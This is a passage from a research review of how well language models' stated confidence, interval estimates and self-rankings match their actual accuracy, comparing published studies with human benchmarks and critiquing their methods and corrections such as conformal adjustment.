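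The five reasoning models in the study were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. The two groups guessed almost equally well, scoring 54.2% and 52.8% respectively, so differences in skill cannot explain the differences in calibration. The reasoning models reported an average confidence of 53.5%, compared with 66.5% for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

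Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check responses for signs that the models had recalled specific values from the tables. They found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. They found almost none in the responses from two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 itself, yet both were better calibrated than any of the chat models. The hard–easy effect also remained when the researchers analyzed only responses with no sign of memorized values.

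### Estimating a total score

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, followed the original quizzes more closely by giving models ten questions at a time. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. People who held or were pursuing a PhD wrote the expert questions.

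In the quiz version, a model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In another version, which the researchers call answer-free confidence estimation, it read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, then answered them in response to a separate prompt. The table averages GPT-4o's results over the three subjects.

| Level | Quiz version: estimated, actual | Answer-free version: estimated, actual |
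|---|---|---|
| High school | 9.3, 8.3 | 9.2, 8.3 |
| College | 8.9, 7.4 | 8.8, 7.4 |
| Expert | 7.3, 4.6 | 6.1, 4.8 |

In the quiz version, GPT-4o's score fell by 3.7 points from the high-school level to the expert level, but its estimate fell by only 2. In the answer-free version, its estimate fell by about 90% as much as its score. The estimates of Moore and Healy's students tracked their scores about as closely, falling by 7.1 points between easy and hard quizzes while their scores fell by 8.2. The students answered different questions, so this comparison is loose.

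The other two models followed difficulty less closely. Claude 3 Sonnet got 24% of the expert physics questions right in the quiz version, with a calibration error of 65 points, so it must have predicted a score of about 90%.

Separating the estimate from the answers reduced the average calibration error from 17.9 points to 13.2 for GPT-4o, from 24.7 to 14.5 for Llama and from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude. (The article's column of averages appears to swap the figures for GPT-4o and Claude, so these averages come from the separate results for each subject and level.) GPT-4o improved nearly entirely on the expert questions, where it had overestimated most. Llama and Claude improved partly because they gave lower estimates in general, which made their calibration worse on easy questions. On college biology, where Llama got about 90% right, its calibration error rose from 5 points to 17.

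Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging them, and that models fall back on a typical high figure. They have not tested this explanation directly. The estimates also depend on details that should not matter. In the quiz version, GPT-4o expected to get 82% of the college chemistry questions right in sets of ten and 96% in sets of five, but its accuracy was about 60% both times. On 100 short factual questions without answer options, its estimate was 78% in the quiz version and 25% in the answer-free version, and it got 36% right in both. The answer-free version is an improvement, since it replaces 42 points of overestimation with 11 points of underestimation, but it is hard to treat either estimate as the model's real opinion of itself.

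### Before and after the task

People usually judge their performance more accurately after a task than before it. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether language models do too. In three of their five experiments, people and models estimated their total score both before and after the task. The tasks were identifying 20 quick sketches, answering 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, and answering 30 questions about an unnamed American university, based on data that was not online. People and models completed a short practice round with feedback before making the first estimate. The human samples had 164, 110 and 110 people, and the researchers ran each model 30 times on the sketches and 100 times on the other tasks, between May 2024 and March 2025.

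| Task | Respondent | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
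| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Haiku's estimates moved closer to the truth after both of its tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so after the trivia. People's estimates moved further from the truth after the trivia, when they expected fewer right answers than guessing would have given them. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's news article about the study for the university, simplifies these results when it reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

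In the table, people's estimates fell after every task, while the models' estimates rose in eight of the ten cases. The fall brought people closer to the truth on the two tasks where they had started too high. The rise took most of the models further from the truth, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had started too low. Xu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o gave higher estimates on expert questions when it had just answered them. Answering questions may itself raise a model's estimate, however good or bad the answers are.

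These experiments also test the regression theory. If a respondent's signals are right on average, the later estimate should lie between the first estimate and the actual score. People's estimates fit this pattern on two of three tasks, but the models' estimates fit it in only three of ten cases, all involving Claude. The clearest failure was Gemini 1.5 Flash on the sketches. It predicted that it would identify ten, identified about one, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. A weighted average of 10 and 1 cannot exceed 10, so its signal, if it had one, must have been far too high.

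Cash and colleagues think that people have cues that models lack, such as how easily an answer came to mind or how uncomfortable they felt while guessing. This explanation fits Gemini's result but does not explain why Haiku improved twice.

In these experiments, the models estimated their total scores, so the results show which models overestimate themselves. After the task, GPT-4o overestimated its score by 3.4 questions out of 22 on the trivia and by 6.6 out of 30 on the university questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its score by about one question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overestimated its own by about one. Overestimation is well documented for GPT-4o and the Gemini models, but not all language models overestimate themselves. The experiments did not measure how certain the models were of their estimated totals, so they provide no evidence about overprecision.

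### Why the experiments disagree about models and people

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models are far more overconfident than people, but Cash and colleagues conclude that models and people judge themselves about equally well, with models doing slightly better. The papers disagree partly because they average differently.

Sun and colleagues compare average gaps, in which one person's overconfidence cancels out another's underconfidence. Cash and colleagues also average the size of each respondent's error, ignoring its direction. The two methods can rank the same respondents differently. After the university questions, Haiku overestimated its score by 3.4 questions on average, and people overestimated theirs by 1.3. But the average size of the error was 4.3 questions for people and 3.6 for Haiku, because people made large errors in both directions, while a hundred runs of the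 same model mostly erred in one. Measured by the size of their errors, the models did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in seven.

Both measures are valid, but the average gap may matter more for mutual optimism. An overconfident leader may face an underconfident one, and their errors then partly cancel. If both governments consult the same model and it always errs in the same direction, their errors are more likely to add up.

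Question difficulty also affects the comparison. Because stated confidence changes much less than accuracy, a researcher can make most models look overconfident by choosing hard questions and underconfident by choosing easy ones. o1 stated 96% confidence on Sun and colleagues' questions and was 15 points overconfident. With the same confidence on Michael and colleagues' science trivia, where the average model got about 96% right, it would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. The nine-point average gap in Michael and colleagues' study would also change with a different mix of tests.

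A single model's overconfidence depends on where the questions come from. GPT-3.5 was about 60 points overconfident on the questions generated from Wikidata. But in the first of Cash and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games over nine weeks in 2023, and it got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%. Over ten weeks, 502 people got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT's estimate was also fairly close for the winners of nine Academy Awards, where it averaged 5.2 correct predictions and estimated 5.8.

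Forecasts like these require little self-knowledge. Anyone who picks the favourites only has to know how often favourites win, which a model can learn from text. Public test questions have a different problem, which is that a model may have seen them and their answers in training. This would raise its accuracy and make it look less overconfident than it would be on new questions.

Newer models are not consistently better calibrated. The reasoning models did well on the lifespan test, and o1 had the smallest gap of the five models in Sun and colleagues' study. But Michael and colleagues showed models prepared answers, 52% of them correct, and presented them as the models' own earlier work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported an average confidence of 60%, and the newer Sonnet 4 reported 96%. GPT-4o also overestimated its scores in 2025 by more than GPT-3.5 overestimated its forecasts in 2023 and 2024,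 though the tasks were different.

Other replications test overconfidence as one of many human biases. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT as "highly overconfident", which could mean any of the three errors. The published version tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter to business managers. According to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, ChatGPT showed human-like biases in about half of the tests, and these biases may change from one model version to the next.

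The newest models in these experiments, such as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. A stronger model from late 2026 might get nearly every question on the older tests right and look underconfident, as o3 did, without being better at recognizing its own mistakes. Testing it fairly would require new questions that it often gets wrong.

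## Tests of how wide models make their confidence intervals

Unlike item confidence, an interval test can separate overprecision from overestimation. The researcher asks for a quantity, such as the population of Peru, and for a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains it. If well under 90% of the ranges contain the true value over a few hundred questions, the respondent is overprecise. This result does not show overestimation, even if the respondent puts quantities like Peru's population too high, because overestimation means rating one's own performance too highly.

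### Poor guesses and narrow ranges

Coverage depends on the error in the central guesses and the width of the ranges around them. Suppose someone estimates the distances between pairs of cities and gives a 90% range for each. If their errors follow a bell curve around zero, the ranges need to extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the guess to achieve 90% coverage.

| Respondent | Standard deviation of errors | Range around the guess | Coverage |
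|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 100 km | ±165 km | 90% |
| Emil | 200 km | ±330 km | 90% |
| Farah | 200 km | ±165 km | 59% |
| Gus | 100 km | ±82 km | 59% |

Emil guesses badly, but his ranges are wide enough for his errors, so he is not overprecise. Dana's ranges are half as wide as Emil's, but she is not overprecise either, because her guesses are good. Farah and Gus are overprecise to the same degree, so coverage alone does not distinguish between them. Farah guesses as badly as Emil but gives ranges as narrow as Dana's, while Gus guesses as well as Dana but gives ranges half as wide as hers. Better information would help Farah, whereas Gus only needs to widen his ranges.

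Guesses that err in one direction reduce coverage, as widely scattered guesses do. If Dana's guesses were 150 km too high on average and her ranges stayed the same width, her coverage would fall from 90% to 56%.

People tend to resemble Farah. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people online about quantities that vary, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. The respondents assigned a probability to every range of values, and the researchers compared their answers with the true distributions, mostly from the US Census Bureau. In an experiment with 594 people, the reported distributions were almost as spread out as the true ones. They should have been more spread out than the true ones, because the respondents did not know where each distribution was centred. On average, their confidence exceeded their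 accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Soll and colleagues told some respondents the median of each distribution. These respondents placed their distributions more accurately and so were better calibrated, but their distributions were about as wide as those of people who had not seen the median. The researchers conclude that people know they are unsure about the centre but do not know that they should widen their ranges to allow for it.

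Moore and Healy's students, whose 90% ranges had coverage of 73.1%, provide a human benchmark for the models' results.

### Coverage that ignores the promised level

A calibrated respondent gives wider ranges when asked for 99% confidence instead of 90%, and misses less often. Small language models from 2024 and 2025 have largely failed to do this.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on 500 questions from Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. The answers are rough magnitudes, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10<sup>13</sup>). The researchers asked for ranges at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence, with whole-number powers of ten as endpoints. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage hardly changed with the requested confidence level. GPT-4o mini's ranges,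 for example, contained the answer 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

The researchers list GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-3-mini as the models they tested, but their results give scores for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast and none for Grok-3-mini. They probably tested Grok 4 Fast, since the scores appear under its name. They also found overconfidence in three open models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-32B.

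The answer format may explain some of the flatness, because a small rise in confidence may not justify adding a whole power of ten to a range. But it cannot explain the low coverage, because a calibrated respondent who rounds a range outwards to whole powers of ten will include the truth more often than the stated confidence level. Some of the shortfall could come from the answer key, which contains rough estimates such as the weight of all the ants on Earth.

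Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same flatness without restricting answers to powers of ten. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini almost 7,000 numerical questions and had them give ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results at the lowest and highest levels.

| Questions | Coverage of 60% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges |
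|---|---|---|
| Company finance | 17% | 21% |
| Medicine | 60% | 60% |
| General knowledge | 69% | 67% |
| General knowledge, with step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 80% |

Whether GPT-4o mini looks overprecise therefore depends on the confidence level the researcher requests. When it reasoned step by step about general knowledge, its coverage was 15 points too low for 95% ranges and 21 points too high for 60% ranges. This resembles the lifespan test, in which Michael and colleagues found models too confident in narrow ranges and not confident enough in wide ones. Most interval tests ask models for confidence of 80% or more, and at those levels a respondent who gives the same width whatever level is requested is most likely to look overprecise.

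The width of the ranges did vary by subject. Relative to the size of the numbers involved, both models gave their widest ranges on the finance questions and their narrowest on general knowledge. Bahaj and colleagues infer that the models can gauge to some extent how hard a question is but cannot adjust their confidence when prompted to.

The finance results are the weakest evidence of overprecision here. The questions are about figures in particular companies' reports, but the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues describe has no place for the report. GPT-4o mini may have had to guess without the information it needed. If so, most of its misses came from poor guesses, but even then it should have given much wider ranges.

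### Why coverage runs from 9% to 79%

Two studies from 2026 tested much stronger models and got very different results. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, drawn from a personality survey, two health datasets and the jobs website Glassdoor. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1, three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two DeepSeek models. Their 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

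Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) also tested eleven models in *QuantSightBench*, but asked for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news. The answers came from articles about events between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 news articles. The share of ranges that contained the correct answer varied from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%.

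Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in both studies, so differences between the models cannot explain most of this gap. Its 95% ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time in Hobor and colleagues' test, while its 90% ranges contained it between 65% and 73% of the time in Qin and Andriushchenko's, depending on how long it reasoned. Access to news articles cannot explain the gap either, because the Opus results in the second study come from a version of the test with short background information but no search. The remaining differences are in the questions and the prompts.

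The models' central guesses for the population statistics were poor. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 90%. Haiku's ranges contained the truth only 9.5% of the time. On percentages from the US health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. The models' ranges were too narrow to account for errors this large.

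Some of the news questions, by contrast, had answers that a model could find or already know. One asked how many deaths from that June's Air India crash officials had confirmed by October 2025. Another asked how much annual climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which they settled in November 2024. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that the available information already answered, but these examples suggest that the filter missed some. A model that knows such a figure can give a narrow range that contains it.

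Most models' coverage fell from above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it was over 100,000. Troop numbers or casualties in a major war would often be in the second group, although the study does not report results for military questions separately.

The wording of the prompts may also matter. Hobor and colleagues asked for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In a published survey, that phrase refers to sampling error, which may be only a point or two when thousands of people have answered. A model that imitated such reports would give a range that covers sampling error but not its own uncertainty about the result. Soll and colleagues' respondents made a similar omission. Some questions were also vague. One asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", and the example does not define "extremely high". A respondent who is unsure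 what a question means should widen the range further.

Results from an earlier study, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), fit this explanation. *OpenEstimate* used two of the same sources, the US health survey and Glassdoor, along with PitchBook, a database of investments. For each of 178 statistics, a model chose a type of probability distribution and its parameters. Under the prompt's instructions, the distribution was meant to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. On the health and Glassdoor questions, the best models placed more than 80% of the true values within two standard deviations of their central guess. A calibrated bell curve would include about 95%, so the models still fell short, but by far less than in Hobor and colleagues' test. The models in *OpenEstimate* were also older, and included GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini.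 The comparison is loose, since the questions differed and the 80% figure describes only the best performers.

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, all three widened their ranges as the level rose, but not by enough, so their coverage fell further below the requested level. Leaving the level out of the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. All eleven models in the study also tended to give wider ranges when their guesses were further off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges and still missed 32% of the answers, so poor central guesses must account for much of its low coverage.

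### Forecasts of stock returns

GPT-4o was much better calibrated when it was given the relevant data. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave it five to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. They asked for the next month's expected return, a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Across nearly 10,000 forecasts, the actual return fell within this 80% range 76.9% of the time.

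Company executives do far worse at a similar task. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years and found that their 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models gauge risk better than people do.

The two tasks differ too much to support that conclusion. GPT-4o could read the spread of past returns from its prompt, while a survey respondent normally relies on memory. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of those past returns as the range would have given coverage of 79.0%, slightly better than GPT-4o's. The executives also forecast the market as a whole, and their 13,300 forecasts concern only ten years of returns, so a single crash could make many of their ranges miss at once.

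GPT-4o's central guesses were poor even though its coverage was good. It expected an average monthly return of 2.2%, about twice the actual average of 1.1%. But its ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average, so an error of one point made little difference to coverage. Individual stocks' returns vary so much from month to month that the spread of past returns matters far more to coverage than the exact centre of the range.

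A government estimating how long a war would last has no comparable list of past outcomes. Much more of its uncertainty is about where to centre its range, and Soll and colleagues' respondents left out this kind of uncertainty. Overprecision may also be worse in a crisis. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but those ranges still contained the actual outcome least often at those times.

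### Asking for a whole distribution

A single range gives only two points on a respondent's probability distribution. Renda and colleagues collected complete distributions, and their results were more varied than those of interval tests. The distributions were too narrow on the investment and health questions but too wide on the Glassdoor questions.

To judge the central guesses, the researchers compared them with estimates from five randomly chosen records, such as five patients or five job advertisements. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of the sample estimates. On the Glassdoor questions, the models were less accurate than the samples, but their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. On the investment questions, the models were less accurate than the samples, and their distributions were narrower than those based on the samples. Within a single model, a wider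 distribution was a useful sign of a larger error on the health questions, but not reliably so on the others.

Asking for a distribution may change the confidence researchers are trying to measure. In ten studies by Hu and Simmons (2023), people predicted sports results or other people's preferences, then expressed their confidence through ratings, probabilities or bets. Those who had first filled in a belief distribution were usually more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. The researchers had expected the opposite. Soll and colleagues cite other work in which asking people to assign probabilities to every possible range produced better calibrated distributions than asking for one range. Language models may be less sensitive to the format. When Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for five percentiles instead of the parameters of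 a distribution, the results hardly changed.

In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) plans to compare people and language models directly by collecting belief distributions from both and measuring their mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the values from the centre. A reported distribution with a smaller deviation than the true one will count as overprecise. The study's entry on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of findings, gives this design but no results.

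Moore's measure should set a high bar for finding overprecision, because a respondent whose distribution is exactly as wide as the true one, but in the wrong place, would pass while still being too sure. Most of the people in Soll and colleagues' experiment were close to that position. If language models fail Moore's test, their distributions are too narrow even for someone who knew the right centre.

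### The perception-tunnel account

Epstein and colleagues propose a reason why coverage stays near 65% whatever confidence level the prompt asks for. They suppose that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but uses only a slice of it for each response. The slice contains a fixed share of the total probability, *β*, and its position varies at random between responses. The model then gives a range that would be correct if the slice were the whole distribution. They call this a "perception tunnel".

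If a model promises coverage of *c*, its range contains a share *c* of the slice, and the slice contains a share *β* of the full distribution. Provided that the full distribution is itself well calibrated,

coverage = *β* × *c*

If a model's intervals reflect 65% of its distribution, its 90% confidence intervals should therefore contain the true answer 0.65 × 90% = 58.5% of the time. The table compares this prediction with GPT-4o mini's results. The last column uses the model's token probabilities instead of the ranges it wrote.

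| Promised | Predicted, *β* = 0.65 | Observed, stated ranges | Observed, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% | 90% |

The close match at 99% is not evidence for the account, because 0.65 is the level at which coverage settles. The account does predict that coverage will rise by about six points between 90% and 99%. It rose by one point, but each observed figure has a standard error of about two points, so the data neither confirm the predicted rise nor rule it out.

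Lower levels of confidence provide a better test. Since *β* cannot be more than 1, coverage should never exceed the stated level. But GPT-4o mini's 60% ranges contained the answer 69% of the time on Bahaj and colleagues' general-knowledge questions, and 81% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence against the account, though perhaps not decisive, because some of the answers in these datasets are small whole numbers, such as the three recommended doses of a typhoid vaccine. Ranges that include both endpoints can easily contain such answers more often than the stated level.

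The account also assumes that the full distribution lies around the true value. The models that answered "18%" when the truth was nearer 40% probably had the wrong distribution, so perceiving all of it would not have solved the problem.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more certain after writing out its reasoning, which could plausibly explain why it might consider only a slice of the possible answers. To estimate the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, it might write down an area for the state and an area for a penny, then divide one by the other. Once it has settled on those figures, little uncertainty remains, even if one of them is wrong. Another attempt might use different figures and produce an equally narrow range somewhere else. This resembles Moore's argument that people are too sure because they neglect the ways they could be wrong.

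If the account is right, asking the same question many times should make it possible to correct the ranges. With *β* = 0.65, the lower end of a 90% range is equally likely to fall anywhere from the 3.25th to the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution. The 5th percentile of these lower ends is one twentieth of the way along that span, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is where the lower end of a correct 90% range should be. The same method works for the upper end, using the 95th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any value of *β*, so the correction doesn't require knowing *β*. They report no experiment with it.

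Bahaj and colleagues merged three of GPT-4o mini's ranges for the same question into one that stretched from the lowest end to the highest. Coverage rose from 68% to 76% on general knowledge and from 18% to 34% on finance. A merged range always covers at least as much as each range it contains, so this is weak support for the tunnel. The increase does show that the model's answers differed between attempts, since merging identical ranges would have changed nothing. Averaging the ends of the three ranges did not improve coverage much on any set of questions, and asking the model to propose a better range after seeing its earlier ones reduced coverage.

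### Conformal adjustment

Researchers can correct a model's ranges without knowing why they are too narrow. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses the model's past misses to decide how much wider its future ranges should be. For ranges in powers of ten, Epstein and colleagues' version works like this:

1. Collect the model's ranges for a set of questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the true answer *y* lies outside the range from *L* to *U*. The score is the larger of *L* − *y* and *y* − *U*, which is negative when the answer is inside the range.
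3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the desired coverage by *n* + 1, round up, and find the score in that position.
5. Extend both ends of every new range by that score.

Suppose there are nine questions and the scores are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Five of the nine ranges contain the answer. For 80% coverage, we use the eighth score (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 3, so a new range of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> becomes 10<sup>1</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup>. If the new question resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that its score is 3 or less and the wider range contains the answer.

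Hobor and colleagues needed a different version because the answers to their questions ranged from small fractions to salaries. They divided the error in each central guess by the width of the model's range, then widened new ranges in proportion to their original width. If 95% of past errors were no more than four widths, a guess of 22% with a range of 20% to 24% would get a new range of 6% to 38%. This method preserves the relative widths of the model's ranges, which indicate which questions are harder for it.

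Both groups brought coverage close to the stated level. The method guarantees this for any starting ranges, including ones that a model produced at random, so its success does not show that the models' overconfidence is systematic, although Hobor and colleagues take it as confirmation. How narrow the ranges can remain after the correction is a better sign that the original ranges contained useful information. Epstein and colleagues measured this with the Winkler score, which adds a range's width to a penalty for missing the answer, so lower is better. For GPT-4o mini's 99% ranges, the correction reduced the score from 238 to 109, because the reduction in penalties more than offset the added width.

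Conformal adjustment also doesn't distinguish between Farah and Gus. It widens both sets of ranges until they contain enough right answers, and leaves the central guesses unchanged. Its guarantee is an average over many questions, so some ranges may remain too narrow while others become too wide. Most importantly, the method needs past questions with known answers that resemble the new one. A researcher can find 500 such estimation puzzles, but not 500 crises like the one a government is facing.

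### What token probabilities reveal about stated ranges

GPT-4o mini's token probabilities gave much better coverage than the ranges it wrote. Epstein and colleagues told the model to reply with a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. They then selected numbers, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reached the intended confidence level. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level, and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level.

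This suggests that the model's stated ranges leave out uncertainty that it computes, because when it answers directly, it gives some probability to numbers outside those ranges. The difference also fits the idea that written reasoning narrows the range of answers a model considers, since a model that must reply with one number can't write out its reasoning first.

Some of the improvement may come from a scaling step that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities to suit a set of training questions. The token method's wider ranges also had a worse Winkler score than the stated ranges at the 90% level (33.3 compared with 27.9), although they did better at 95% and 99%. The token probabilities were still overprecise, with coverage five points short at the 90% level and nine points short at the 99% level.

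Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found that a model's internal activity contains information about the spread of its possible answers before it writes anything. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, sequences of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the spread of those samples from the model's internal activity as it finished reading the sequence. The predicted spread closely followed the actual spread.

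The probe reproduces the range of answers the model would give, and that range may itself be too narrow or in the wrong place. Continuing a sequence of numbers is also very different from estimating a fact or forecasting an event. But together with the token probabilities, the result makes it less likely that models write narrow ranges simply because they have no information about their own uncertainty. Some of that information seems to get lost when a model puts its uncertainty into words, and most people who ask it for a forecast will see only the words.

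## Tests of how models rank themselves against others

A language model that expects to beat most people on a chemistry exam may be right, so a test of overplacement needs both the model's and a rival's actual scores, as well as the model's estimates of them. Few studies have all four numbers, and the missing one is often the rival's actual score.

### Rivals played by the model itself

Xu and colleagues followed their quiz experiments with a test of placement. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet how many of ten science questions another person, called "A", could answer. A was an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. To find A's actual score, the researchers told the model that it was that person and had it answer the questions. They then calculated

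score = (other's believed score − other's actual score) − (own believed score − own actual score)

and called a positive result overplacement. Rearranging the terms gives

score = −[(own believed score − other's believed score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)]

The expression in square brackets is Moore and Healy's definition of overplacement, so Xu and colleagues' measure has the opposite sign. All three models placed themselves too low relative to experts, which Xu and colleagues call overplacement, and too high relative to laymen, which they call underplacement. GPT-4o and Llama also placed themselves too high relative to a randomly chosen person. Claude's estimates were close to balanced.

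Even with the sign corrected, the test is flawed because the other person's "actual score" still comes from the model. The models got about as many questions right when they played a layman as when they played an expert, so the test counts almost any difference a model expects between itself and a layman as an error, even when the difference is real. Suppose a model expects to get 6 out of 10 expert-level questions right, gets 5, and expects a random person to get 3. When it plays the random person, it gets 5 again, so its overplacement is measured as (6 − 3) − (5 − 5) = 3. But a real person with no training in the subject, guessing among four options, would get about 2.5. With that score, the model's overplacement is only (6 − 3) − (5 − 2.5) = 0.5.

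Since accuracy was about the same in every role, the results mainly show that the models estimated their own scores to be lower than experts' and higher than laymen's, which is reasonable. In a related experiment, Xu and colleagues assigned the models a race, a gender and an age, and asked them to estimate their own scores in that role. Llama's and Claude's estimates fell below their accuracy for every group, although the role hardly changed their accuracy. The estimates seem to depend more on the description of the test-taker than on the model's ability.

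### A guessing game against people and other AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, inferred how models rank themselves against others from their guesses in a game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0. A low guess implies that a player expects the others to reason through many steps.

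In October 2025, Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent, which the prompts described as "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". The table shows some of the median guesses.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
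| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |

In 21 of the 28 models, the median guess was significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against models "like you" than against other AIs. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans.

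The evidence for one step of this ranking is much stronger than for the other. Across the 21 models, guesses against humans averaged 15.6 points higher than guesses against other AIs, a very large effect with a Cohen's *d* (the average gap divided by its standard deviation across models) of 2.58. The gap between other AIs and models "like you" averaged only 1.15 points, with a *d* of 0.65. Only nine of the 21 models had a lower median against models like themselves. (The article's text gives the number as eight, but its full table shows nine.) The other 12 had a median of 0 against other AIs, so their median against models like themselves could not be lower, although nearly all of them guessed 0 more consistently against models like themselves.

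Kim also selected the 21 models because they fit the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim excluded it because its median guess rose by half a point against models like itself. Including all seven excluded models reduces the average gap from 1.15 points to 0.45, mostly because of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

Another, simpler explanation for the small gap is that a model can predict copies of itself better than it can predict other AIs. A player who expects every opponent to pick the same number as it does can settle only on 0, because two thirds of any other shared number is lower than that number. But "other AI models" could include GPT-3.5, which guesses 50. A model could therefore guess lower against its copies without thinking that it or they are cleverer than other AIs.

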